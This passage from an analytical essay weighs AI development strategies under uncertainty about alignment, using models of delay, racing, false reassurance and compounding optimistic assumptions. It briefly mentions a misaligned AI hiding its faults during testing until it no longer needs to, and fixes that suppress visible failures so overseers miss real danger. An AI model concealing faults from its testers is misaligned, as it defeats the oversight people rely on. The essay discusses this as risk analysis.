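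A perfect test like this is worth waiting a year for if credence in the fatal worlds is above about 46%, compared with 97% for a delay that provides no information. Someone who assumes alignment is tractable would see no reason to run the test, because it helps only in the fatal worlds, which that assumption excludes.

Real tests would be worse, so another version of Bostrom's model uses tests that a riskier system is only more likely to fail. These tests rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but they are better at identifying terrible systems, and they still raise the expected value of the best policy. Bostrom expects the most useful testing and the fastest safety progress to come soon after developers have a system that is ready to launch, because they can then study that system directly. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach that point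 quickly and then pause, often for months or a few years.

That advice is hard to reconcile with MIRI's. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can predict when a system will become dangerous, so developers who wait until they have the finished system may stop too late. Kokotajlo adds that a capable misaligned AI might pass the tests by hiding its faults until it no longer needs to. If either is right, a last-minute pause is least likely to help when it is most needed. Bostrom objects that early halts can shift development to less careful developers or turn into a permanent ban.

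Plan A and Bostrom's model disagree less than their launch dates suggest. At today's death rates, each person loses about 300 years of life to a ten-year delay if launching without it would have been safe. But in Plan A, expert-level AI cures many diseases during the 2030s, and Bostrom finds that lower death rates before launch make a longer wait worthwhile. How much longer depends on the discount rate, and he doubts that medical advances would reach most of the world quickly.

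### Whose lives count?

Critics of Bostrom's paper object that it gives no weight to people who are not yet born. On its assumptions, a choice that ends humanity is bad only because it shortens the lives of those now alive. But many people want their children to have children, and would consider the end of humanity a loss even if everyone died peacefully at 80.

Bostrom acknowledges the restriction and leaves other perspectives for future work. He also mentions his 2003 argument that very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they reduce the risk of extinction. His restricted view is what philosophers call person-affecting, and it has serious defenders. It holds that an outcome can be better or worse only for particular people, so nobody is wronged by never existing, but a patient who dies during a halt loses a life they already have and want to keep.

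Counting future people can change the verdict completely, depending on what one thinks they would gain from superintelligence. If humanity never built superintelligence and survived for another 100,000 years at its present size, there would be about 100,000 years of future life for each person alive today. The table compares a permanent halt with an immediate launch that is fatal in hard worlds and safe in tractable ones, with all gains and losses in years of life per person now alive.

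| Whose lives count | Gain from a halt in hard worlds | Cost of a halt in tractable worlds | Halt is better if credence in hard worlds is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 40 | 1,360 | 97% |
| Future people too, with equally large futures either way | 100,040 | 1,360 | 1.3% |
| Future people too, with a future ten times larger after a safe launch | 100,040 | 901,360 | 90% |

Future generations make the halt about 2,500 times more valuable in hard worlds. In the second row, someone who ignores hard worlds will choose wrongly unless they are almost certain that alignment is tractable. In the third row, a permanent halt also gives up most of what humanity could have become, so launching is better again unless the credence in hard worlds is very high. MIRI would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, which is one reason it wants the halt to end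 once people know how to proceed safely.

A temporary halt avoids most of that loss. Suppose the risk at launch is 20% and a year's delay would reduce it. If only people alive now count, the delay must lower the risk by at least about two percentage points to be worthwhile. If 100,000 years of future life per person are also at stake, and the delay does not shorten that future, a reduction of about 0.03 points is enough. Someone who cares about future generations can therefore favour a long delay even if they think a permanent ban would be a disaster.

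Counting future people adds much less to the value of a halt if the halt only postpones a catastrophe. A ten-year delay then adds ten years of human life on Earth, but everyone who would have been born later is lost either way. The much larger gains in the table require the halt to last permanently, or at least until people find a way to build the AI safely.

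## How can a plan made for tractable worlds do damage in hard ones?

A plan that looks best in tractable worlds can shorten the time people have left in hard ones and reduce their chance of stopping the AI. Some plans might even make the eventual disaster worse than extinction.

### Speeding up AI

Alignment work often makes AI more useful, and companies spend the money from useful products on developing more capable systems faster. If alignment is tractable, this speedup may do little harm, and people get the benefits of safe AI sooner. In a hard world, disaster comes earlier, which leaves less time to arrange a halt.

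The best-known dispute about this is over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano defended his work on it at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have dealt with the basic ones, and that several more ambitious proposals use the same techniques. He thought the side effect on capabilities was small, because safety researchers were a small part of the field and other people would have developed RLHF anyway. His "wild" guess was that his work had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

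A critic in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought this far too low. ChatGPT had just become a huge success, which the critic credited mostly to RLHF and considered equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that a chatbot trained on good sample dialogues would have done nearly as well. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so the extra $10 billion was 2–5% of it. Christiano guessed that an increase of that size might bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks. The critic thought this money was three to five times as harmful as the average dollar, which would raise the estimate to three to ten weeks. People who can't prevent the disaster would then each lose a few weeks of life. The lost time would matter more if it determined whether governments agreed to a halt.

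Another commenter objected that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had done no good either. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters, and that most research has its effect this way. But causing harm sooner matters too. A planner who discounts a project's side effects because someone else would have caused them has to discount its benefits for the same reason.

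More recent evidence is mixed. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* claims that alignment advances almost always shorten the time to powerful AI. For example, tools for seeing inside a model help developers improve it. But *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text to a model's training data improved its alignment with only "a marginal effect on general capabilities". That suggests this technique doesn't directly speed up capabilities much, but the paper doesn't measure how much more a better-behaved model would earn, which was the main worry about RLHF. Automated research could also widen the gap between capabilities and safety. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that AI may speed up safety research less than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure.

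Some people respond by holding work back. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* quotes Connor Leahy's advice to be careful about sharing alignment research and perhaps to avoid some kinds altogether. Others want to speed up capabilities that alignment researchers could use. A commenter on *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* who was sympathetic to that idea accepted that it would have some effect on general capabilities and that companies might already be doing the work.

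*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would measure how closely each project's results track general capability and pay only for projects below a set limit. In the paper's model, the fund can tolerate more leakage into capabilities when deployment is far off, and less when a lot of safety work remains. A project that is acceptable if alignment is nearly solved may therefore be unacceptable if alignment is hard.

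### False reassurance

Developers can also do harm by fixing the failures that people notice. These fixes may be steps towards a full solution in a tractable world, but in a hard one they remove the warning signs and leave the danger.

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can easily understand it. They are unlikely to release a system while a legible problem remains open, but they may well release one with problems they don't understand. Solving the legible problems therefore leads to an earlier release and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Wei Dai concludes that work on legible problems may have little or even negative value, and that making an illegible problem easy to understand is almost as good as solving it.

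A fix that suppresses symptoms can make the absence of failures much less informative. Suppose an obvious failure would appear before release in 80% of hard worlds and 20% of tractable ones. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in hard worlds who sees no failure should lower it to about 0.37. Then suppose developers learn to suppress the symptoms, so that obvious failures appear in only 20% of hard worlds and 5% of tractable ones. Seeing no failure should now lower the credence only to about 0.66. But a minister who also starts at 0.7 and doesn't know about the change will still lower it to about 0.37.

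Good test scores can mislead in the same way. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that safety research has to show what nobody can make a system do, whereas most AI research has to show what it can do. The 0.1% of cases that failed are therefore more informative than a score of 99.9%. The automated researchers described earlier raised scores on known failures, and these higher scores are the results most likely to reassure a minister.

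Several readers doubted that leaders would hold back a system because of a visible problem. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". If that is typical, fixing visible failures does little harm in hard worlds, because the failures would not have stopped anyone from deploying the system. But a planner who relies on this argument should also expect little from voluntary restraint.

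Christiano had answered a similar criticism of RLHF. He argued that researchers can still train models without it to study the underlying faults, and that without RLHF developers would have tried cruder fixes rather than looked for deeper ones. This is a good answer where researchers are concerned, but a weaker one for politicians, who mostly see the finished product.

Safety progress can speed up AI even when it misleads nobody. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing labs that each choose how much computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model assumes an initial 75% risk of catastrophe. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept to their old pace, the risk would fall to 63%. But the labs respond by raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, so the risk falls only to 66%. The faster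 race also cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit from larger improvements. Safety research still lowers the risk overall, so this effect alone would not make it harmful.

### Money, people and political support

A grant for alignment research can't also fund a treaty campaign. How much damage this does in hard worlds depends on whether the resources could have been used elsewhere. Money is easy to redirect, but a good researcher may be a poor lobbyist. The effect on political support is harder to assess. Officials who expect companies to solve the problem have less reason to back a treaty, but research can also provide the evidence that persuades them, as Anthropic hoped its work on measuring safety would do.

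*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* makes the stronger claim that research can do harm even if it takes nothing from advocacy. Without regulation, new safeguards are optional. Adopting them slows cautious labs down, so reckless labs that ignore them pull ahead. Investors then favour the leaders, whose more capable systems help them improve faster, until the least careful lab is in front. The essay recommends spending more on lobbying, ideally without cutting research.

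The essay's weakest premise, by its own account, is that safety slows a lab down. Unsafe labs may have accidents that set them back, and business customers may prefer a safer supplier. In Gan's model, when one lab slows sharply, its rivals also slow somewhat, and the total risk falls. However, the model gives every lab the same growth in computing power, so it leaves out the investors who are central to the essay's argument. The essay gives a reason to pair research with regulation, but it does not show that the research makes things worse.

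### Near misses

The worst outcome considered so far is that everyone dies. Brian Tomasik argues on his website, Reducing Suffering, that an AI with almost the right goals could cause a worse one. If its designers tried to give it human values and got them slightly wrong, it might create a great many minds that suffer. An AI with goals unrelated to human values, such as making as many paperclips as possible, might kill everyone but would have no particular reason to create such minds.

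In Tomasik's first example, an AI has a perfect description of what people value, but an error reverses its sign, so the AI works to produce the worst outcome they can imagine. He hopes this is unrealistic, but similar slips happen. In 2016 a member of Hillary Clinton's campaign staff meant to call a hacker's email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". A reply of gibberish would have done less damage. In his second example, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates vast numbers of minds with severe mental illness.

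The risk of a near miss is almost zero if nobody works on alignment and zero if the work succeeds perfectly, so it must peak somewhere in between. Extra work can get people past that peak in a tractable world, but in a hard world they can't get past it, and the same work may only raise the risk. If a near miss is 100 times as bad as success is good, raising its probability by 0.01 percentage points cancels the benefit of raising the probability of success by one percentage point.

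Tomasik says it isn't obvious that near misses would cause more suffering overall than AIs with alien goals. A paperclip-maker might simulate creatures in agony because the results were useful to it, while a nearly aligned AI might at least avoid the worst tortures. He also thinks there are better responses than doing less alignment research, such as designing systems so that a small error can't turn a good goal into a terrible one. Nobody has measured the probability of any of these outcomes, and an example as extreme as the reversed sign can dominate a calculation even if its probability is a guess. But a planner who scores every failure as 0 has assumed that near misses are impossible or no worse than extinction.

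### A race in which everyone shares the ruin

Racing to build AI first can look sensible to someone who expects to lose either way. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, sets out the reasoning in a model with two players, such as the United States and China. Each can deploy a very capable AI worth V, at a cost of I. The AI is aligned with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it is misaligned, both players suffer a loss of D, whoever deployed it. In the simplest version the first to deploy takes the whole prize, so the payoffs are

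leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from ruin is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, no matter how large D is.

Suppose V is 100, I is 10, D is 300 and the AI has an even chance of being aligned.

| What happens | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
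| Player 1 deploys | −110 | −150 | −260 |
| Player 2 deploys | −150 | −110 | −260 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A player who expects the other to deploy would rather lose 110 than 150, so it goes first. With these figures, racing is attractive whenever the prize is worth more than 20. But deploying is worth it in its own right only if the prize is above 320, and good for the two players together only if it is above 620. Tan calls the range from 20 to 320 the "suicide region". If D rises to 3,000, the region runs from 20 to 3,020.

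The cancellation assumes that a rival's failure would destroy the player too, so the player's own haste adds no harm in the bad case. In the terms used earlier, each player sets D_H to 0. That is correct only if the rival is certain to deploy and has the same chance of failure. If the rival deploys with probability q when the player waits, the expected loss from waiting is 150q, and waiting beats deploying whenever q is below 73%. With a D of 3,000, that threshold rises to about 97%, so a worse catastrophe does deter a player who sees some chance that the rival will hold back.

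Each player's reasoning can therefore be valid even though the result is a disaster for both. Player 1 takes Player 2's deployment as given, but Player 2 deploys only because it makes the same assumption about Player 1. The loss cancels out when each player compares their own options, but it still counts twice in their combined total.

The race gets worse when a player believes it is more careful than its rival. If Player 1 thinks its own AI has a 50% chance of being aligned and the rival's only 40%, it expects waiting to lower its payoff by 180 instead of 150. Tan calls this extra reason to go first the "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the catastrophe. Both sides can believe they are the safer one, but at most one of them is right. Tan finds this kind of reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman.

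Racing can also make a tractable world hard. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of systems for safety work before the next one replaces it. Less safety work then gets done at every level of capability.

In other models, fear of disaster can do more to prevent it than in Tan's. In *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), two firms can each learn whether the other has stopped. Once the risk is high enough, each prefers to stop if and only if its rival does. If they learn of each other's decisions quickly, they stop in time. If the news travels too slowly, or if each suspects that the other will never stop, they may continue until disaster is certain. In the same economists' *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can pause and restart while safety research catches up. Unrestrained racing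 is stable when the risk is low but not when it is high. Firms in both of these models can respond to each other before it is too late, whereas Tan's game ends as soon as one player deploys.

An experiment suggests that people in a race pay more attention to their rival than to the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option. In exploratory analysis, they chose it more often after their opponent did, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. The experiment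 does not test Tan's cancellation, because the risk fell only on the player who took it.

### If others will build it anyway

A lab can accept all this and still reply that it can't control its rivals. If they will build the system anyway, the lab's restraint changes little in hard worlds, and it may as well plan for tractable ones. This is often true of small actors. Christiano guessed that even a leading researcher moved the arrival of powerful AI by only a few days.

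For a leading lab, the effect could be larger. When one of the three labs in Gan's model cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A rule binding all three to the same cut would lower the risk to 6%, so one lab acting alone achieves 27% of the reduction that the rule would. This supports the reply in part, since most of the benefit depends on the other labs, but one lab still lowers the risk by 18 percentage points.

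However, the result depends on an assumption that may fail in hard worlds. In Gan's model each lab contributes a third of the danger, so a lab that almost stops removes nearly a third of it. Even if its rivals carried on at full speed, the risk would fall to about 61%. But if nobody can make a finished system safe, two labs are enough to cause the disaster. One lab's restraint would then gain only a short delay, about two months in Gan's model.

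The reply also has the same flaw as the reasoning in Tan's model. If all three labs use it, each is right that the others will go ahead, but only because they all use it. Their leaders seem to know this. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said "I think so". Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce it. In September six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that commits them to safety controls and audits, but Gan points out that it sets no limit on their speed. A lab that believes the reply can still press for such a limit while it races.

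To determine how much one lab's restraint matters, researchers would need to know how quickly rivals find out that a lab has slowed down and how they respond. They would also need to know whether different labs' systems would fail independently, because one lab's restraint removes much less danger if every system would fail for the same reason. They could measure how much each alignment research project adds to capabilities and revenue. To study false reassurance, they could check how often a visible failure has delayed a product's release, and for how long.

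### Should one lab slow down?

Gan's figures make it possible to put racing through the break-even test. The choice is between racing at full speed and slowing down alone, under these assumptions:

1. The risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. Worlds that would survive at that speed count as tractable, with a credence of 0.25, and the rest count as hard.
2. Slowing down alone cuts the risk to 57% and causes no new catastrophes. It therefore saves 18 / 75, or 24%, of the hard worlds.
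3. A safe future scores 100 if this lab leads and 60 if a rival does, because the lab believes it would use its power better. A catastrophe scores 0.
4. The lab has a one-in-three chance of leading if it races and almost none if it slows down.
5. Delay has no cost of its own.

In tractable worlds, racing scores 73.3 on average (one third of 100 plus two thirds of 60) and slowing down scores 60, so racing gains 13.3. In hard worlds, racing scores 0 and slowing down scores 0.24 × 60 = 14.4, so racing loses 14.4. The break-even loss is only (0.25 / 0.75) × 13.3, or about 4.4, so the lab should slow down. If it assumed alignment was tractable, it would count only the gain of 13.3 and race.

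On these assumptions, slowing down is better if it cuts the overall risk by more than about 5.6 percentage points. If failures have a common cause, the true reduction could be well below the 18 points in Gan's model, and racing could be the better choice for a lab acting alone.

The starting risk matters too. Gan also runs the model with a 25% risk at full speed, which makes the credence in tractable worlds 0.75. A rule binding every lab then cuts the risk by about 21 points. To justify slowing down alone, a lab would have to cut the risk by nearly 17 points, about four fifths as much, so a lab this optimistic should probably race if it can't get an agreement. Under a common rule, however, it would keep its one-in-three chance of leading, so it would give up only time in tractable worlds, whichever estimate of the risk is right.

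## What goes wrong when hopeful assumptions pile up?

A planner who assumes that alignment is tractable may also assume that there will be enough time, that the leading lab will be careful and that one particular method will work. Like the first, each new assumption can seem justified because everything looks lost without it. Yudkowsky's April 2022 post is largely about what happens to people who keep reasoning this way.

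He makes four claims against the expected-utility argument:

1. People adopt such assumptions repeatedly and do not keep count.
2. The worlds where humanity survives mostly don't contain the particular miracle that someone assumed.
3. A scheme that looks 40% likely to work has practically no chance.
4. Desperate schemes usually do harm.

The first two rest partly on the rules of probability. The other two are empirical, as is the claim that people lose count. Yudkowsky supports all three mostly with analogies and his own experience. He also complains that anyone who plans on a falsehood has stepped out of reality, but people can use a working assumption without believing it.

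### How quickly the credence runs out

Suppose a planner makes five independent assumptions and has a credence of 0.3 in each. The table shows how far the joint credence and the break-even loss fall as each assumption is added.

| Assumptions | Credence left | Break-even loss for a gain of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 43 |
| 2 | 9% | 9.9 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.81% | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.24% | 0.24 |

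Someone who considers the assumptions one at a time may not notice this. When they reach the fifth, they see a 30% chance and think a loss of 43 would be acceptable, although the largest acceptable loss for all five together is only 0.24.

As the list grows, the planner also starts to exclude different kinds of worlds. After five assumptions, the plan leaves out the hard worlds as well as tractable ones where the chosen method fails and somebody else's would have worked. A scheme that takes money and people from other projects can do a lot of damage in those tractable worlds, so the actual loss may rise even as the amount the planner can tolerate falls.

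Yudkowsky says that if the argument did justify risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use it exactly once. The formula sets no such limit. A plan that gains 100 and loses 5 passes with two of these assumptions and fails with three. A plan that loses 50 fails with one, and a plan that loses nothing passes with any number. The one-use rule is useful mainly for people who won't multiply the probabilities, since six independent assumptions at 50% leave more credence (1.6%) than a single assumption at 1%.

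### When one success makes the next more likely

Hopeful assumptions are often linked. Suppose there is a 25% chance that people will learn to understand what happens inside AI systems. If they do, each of the five assumptions has a 90% chance of being true, and if they don't, each has a 10% chance. Each assumption still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that all five are true is 14.8%, about 60 times what it would be if they were independent. The break-even loss for a gain of 100 rises from 0.24 to 17. If the first assumption turns out to be true, the chance of the second rises from 30% to 70%, and if the second is also true, the chance of the third rises to 87%.

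In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016), Yudkowsky warned against ignoring such links. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver had given Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that Trump had to pass six stages with a 50% chance at each. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four. Two more stages at 50% would have left him a 25% chance, but prediction markets put his chance at 74%. Silver should have estimated each stage's probability assuming Trump had already passed the earlier ones. Yudkowsky added that people overlook alternative routes and avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely.

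Pessimists about AI can make the same mistake. In the imagined dialogue *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, one speaker argues that two dozen things will change once AI is more powerful than people, and that nobody could deal with them all on the first try. The other replies that if someone splits a claim into 24 parts and gives each an independent probability of 0.95, the claim will seem to have a probability of only 0.29, even if its true probability is 0.9.

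Multiplying is still correct if each probability takes the earlier successes into account, as a commenter on the dialogue points out. A commenter on Yudkowsky's warning recalls that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, broke questions into stages all the time. The figure of 0.24% is therefore right for five independent assumptions that are all necessary, and anyone who uses a higher figure should be able to explain what links the assumptions.

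Links between assumptions can also make a plan less likely to succeed. If developers fixed three problems only after each one appeared, there is reason to doubt that they will prevent a fourth from doing damage.

### Assumptions that every route needs

In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish replies to Yudkowsky that convenient assumptions differ from "things that have to work in order to avoid extinction". If survival requires solving three problems, X, Y and Z, then work on X can save people only if others solve Y and Z. Someone choosing between two projects on X can assume that Y and Z will be solved, however unlikely that is, as long as the projects cost the same and have the same side effects.

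*AI Options, not ‘Optimism’* makes a stronger version of this argument. It argues that nothing else matters unless people can steer superintelligent AI, so anyone working on another problem can assume that such AI will help. The AI might, for example, check that software is secure or make it possible to build defences quickly. This is the strongest argument for treating hopeful assumptions as linked, because one success would make many others easier. But if a halt could also save humanity, steerable superintelligence is not always necessary, and a planner who assumes it leaves out the worlds where the halt matters.

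Suppose there are two routes, either of which would be enough. The technical route needs both a new training method, which has a 20% chance, and a careful leading lab, which has a 30% chance. The other route is a treaty, which has a 10% chance. All three chances are independent. A crash project would raise the method's chance to 30%, but it would also lead officials to think the labs had the problem under control, which would cut the treaty's chance to 6%.

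| | Survival without the project | Survival with the project |
|---|---|---|
| If the leading lab is careful | 28% | 34.2% |
| If it is not | 10% | 6% |
| Overall | 15.4% | 14.5% |

Someone who assumes the lab is careful would calculate that the project raises the chance of survival by 6.2 percentage points, but it actually lowers it by about 0.9 points. If no treaty were possible, the project would raise the chance of survival from 6% to 9%, and it would do no harm to assume the lab is careful. Ladish's distinction is sound, but an assumption that is essential to a planner's own approach may not be essential to survival.

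### What do the surviving worlds look like?

Yudkowsky expects the survivors, if there are any, to be people who kept facing the facts and improved their general position until something unexpectedly went well, rather than people who bet on one particular piece of luck. A particular lucky event can't be more likely than at least one lucky event of any kind, and how much less likely it is depends on how many ways there are to succeed.

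On Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, a play-money prediction market that Yudkowsky set up, traders bet on what the reason will be if things go well. The leading answer, at 19% in one snapshot and 17% in another, was that something simple just works, such as training a model on human data and then training it to be kind. "Something wonderful" that was not on the list stood at 16% in the first snapshot and 8% in the second. Going by these prices, a planner who assumes any single route leaves out at least four fifths of the good outcomes.

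But four of the answers describe alignment as fairly manageable: the leading one, AI progress gradual enough for people to keep up, ordinary methods succeeding in the time available, and AI systems doing the alignment research. These add up to 55% in the first snapshot and 53% in the second, so the prices support a general assumption that alignment is tractable much better than they support any particular scheme. They are still weak evidence. As one trader noted, nobody can collect on a bet that humanity dies out, and an outcome counts as okay in this market only if it achieves at least a fifth of the best possible future.

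Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2023 for "success without dignity". He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the field of AI safety stopped growing and had no surprising insights. He thought it might be easy to align AI systems roughly as capable as people. Those systems could then outnumber misaligned ones, do much of the remaining safety research and help enforce standards. He also thought fairly simple measures, such as training some AIs to look for faults in others, might be enough to reach that point.

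He also thinks most successful human projects look like a mess from close up, and cites the eradication of smallpox. He expects some safety measures to fail, some good ideas to go unused and some people at the best labs to be reckless, but he does not think these failures must lead to catastrophe. In his view, people who think only a miracle can help tend to focus on buying time and finding brilliant researchers. He thinks security, standards, clear communication and a good reputation with regulators could each improve the odds.

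Karnofsky admits that his picture is vague and possibly wishful. He was hopeful partly because models at the time learned mostly by predicting human text and very little from being rewarded for results, and he guessed that this would get worse. But even if he is right, his optimism does not support a desperate scheme. If many ordinary efforts each have some chance of mattering, a scheme that damages them puts more at risk. Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagree strongly about the odds, but both give a planner reason not to sacrifice everything else for one idea.

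### Choosing the scheme that looks best

Yudkowsky compares alignment to building rockets and securing computers, where designs that seem sound fail in ways nobody predicted. He would give perhaps a 50% chance to a scheme that seemed to him certain to work, and 0% to one that seemed 40% likely to work.

The two figures are roughly consistent if unforeseen problems divide the odds of success by about 100. A 99% chance then becomes 50%, and a 40% chance becomes 0.7%. But he gives no record of past schemes from which to estimate that factor. If the factor is right, a scheme that seemed to have a 40% chance of gaining 100 has positive expected value only if failure would lose less than 0.7, rather than less than 67.

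Smith and Winkler (2006) gave a statistical reason to expect some discount. In *The optimizer's curse*, they showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if none of their estimates is biased, because the highest estimate is likely to be one that random error pushed up. In their example, quoted in EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly 0 and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 0.85 on average.

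In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charities. Half were well understood, and the other half were speculative, with estimation errors four times as large. The two groups were equally good on average. Someone who picked the highest estimate chose a speculative charity 93% of the time, and most of those choices were wrong. Picking the highest estimate from only the well-understood group saved nearly twice as many lives.

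To correct for this, titotal shrinks each estimate towards a prior guess, here that the charity does nothing. The estimate is multiplied by

1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true effects)²).

For the well-understood charities, the errors were half as spread out as the true effects, which gives a factor of 0.8. For the speculative ones, they were twice as spread out, which gives 0.2. A speculative charity therefore has to look four times as good to be picked. With this correction, the simulation picked a well-understood charity 90% of the time and chose the right group 75% of the time.

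If an untested alignment scheme resembles the speculative charities, an estimated gain of 100 in tractable worlds should shrink to 20. At a credence of 0.3, the scheme's break-even loss then falls from 43 to 8.6. This discount is large but much smaller than Yudkowsky's. Shrinking an estimate by a factor of 100 would require errors about ten times as spread out as the real differences between schemes.

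Nobody knows either spread for alignment research. Charity evaluators face the same difficulty, even though they have far more data. GiveWell doesn't explicitly correct for the curse, although it multiplies the measured benefit of treating children for worms by 0.13 because the evidence comes mostly from one experiment. Errors that all the options share weaken the curse, because they don't affect which option looks best. But researchers who are too hopeful about every scheme will still overestimate the one that looks best.

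### When anyone can act alone

The people who make plans also differ in how optimistic they are, and sometimes only the most optimistic person's judgement matters. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. All the members want what is best for everyone, but each makes an independent error in judging the action. If the action is harmful, the whole group suffers when even one member mistakenly thinks it is good and takes it. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, to do it. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

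Suppose an action has a true value of −1, and the errors in people's estimates of that value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each person has a 16% chance of judging the action good, and the chance that at least one of N people does so is 1 − 0.84^N. Now suppose that the whole loss of 1 comes from hard worlds (after weighting by credence), and everyone leaves those worlds out. Their estimates will be centred on 0 instead of −1, so each person has a 50% chance of going ahead.

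| People able to act | Chance that someone acts, hard worlds included | Chance that someone acts, hard worlds left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 50% |
| 2 | 29% | 75% |
| 4 | 50% | 94% |
| 10 | 82% | 99.9% |

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position share their evidence and reasoning first. If they can't, each should ask how good the action would seem if everyone else had decided against it. In a version of the model where true values are also spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, four people do best if each acts only when their estimate is above 1. For an action worth −1, this threshold cuts the chance that at least one of them acts from 50% to about 9%.

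The curse also applies to people who can block something good. If a treaty needs every country to ratify it, the most pessimistic government decides the outcome, and should ask why no other government objects before it refuses.

This partly supports Yudkowsky's claim about desperate schemes. It explains why people carry out harmful schemes too often, but does not show that most schemes are harmful. It also doesn't apply to a research project that fails without affecting anyone else. A commenter on *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* also argued that it is much easier to invent a plan that does huge damage than one that solves the problem. If 19 people in 20 produce a plan worth 1 and the other produces one worth −20, the group does slightly more harm than good. Ladish replied that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out.

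Even sensible plans can get in each other's way. Another commenter imagined 100 people playing to their own outs without shared leadership, and expected much of their work to conflict. For example, one group might help a careful lab stay ahead while another campaigns for a treaty to stop all labs. Suppose each group raises its own route's chance of success by 2 percentage points and lowers the other's by 3. Each group sees its own gain, but both routes end up 1 point less likely to succeed. The groups would have done better to agree on one route, or to look for work that helps both.

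### When an assumption becomes a belief

A planner can do all this arithmetic correctly and still go wrong if their credences drift. Suppose someone works for months on the assumption that a claim is true, and their credence in it rises from 30% to 70% although they have learned nothing new. The most they would risk losing if the claim is false, in return for a gain of 100 if it is true, rises from 43 to 233.

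*Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* describes this happening within a single session. The organiser of a planning workshop asked three young alignment researchers to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* by planning every move in advance. Each looked at a level for a while, said it seemed impossible unless some doubtful guess about the rules was true, and then gave that guess a probability of about 70%. When the plan failed, they made another guess and again gave it about 70%, although one of them once said 60%. All nine guesses were wrong. If the stated probabilities had been accurate and the guesses independent, all nine would be wrong only about once in 40,000 times.

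The reasoning had some basis, because the game's designers make sure that every level has a solution. Ruling out other ideas is therefore some evidence for the remaining one, but the researchers had not thought of every idea. Alignment has no guaranteed solution, so a plan's need for an assumption is no evidence that the assumption is true.

Three people playing a deliberately tricky game are a small sample. A later group that included more experienced and more pessimistic people did better. One member solved the level on the first attempt. Another failed but had given a suitably low estimate of their chance of success. A third estimated about a 50% chance before each of three attempts, expecting to be surprised, and was still shaken by how unexpected the errors were.

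The organiser is more hopeful about researchers who list their basic assumptions and think through what they would do if those were false. To prevent drift, planners should write down their credence in each assumption, given that the earlier ones on the list are true, before relying on it. They should multiply these credences and keep the result next to the plan's expected gain and possible losses. They should also write down what evidence would change their minds. Anyone who later wants to raise a credence from 0.3 to 0.7 would then have to explain what they had learned since.

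Records help most when planners can score their predictions, which is hard in alignment because the final result may come too late. The organiser also found that practising on general quiz questions improved their estimates on those questions within hours, but helped much less with questions they cared about. Researchers would therefore do better to practise on their own work, for example by predicting whether a training method will still succeed on the next, larger model and then checking the result.

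## What do maximin, minimax regret and robustness recommend?

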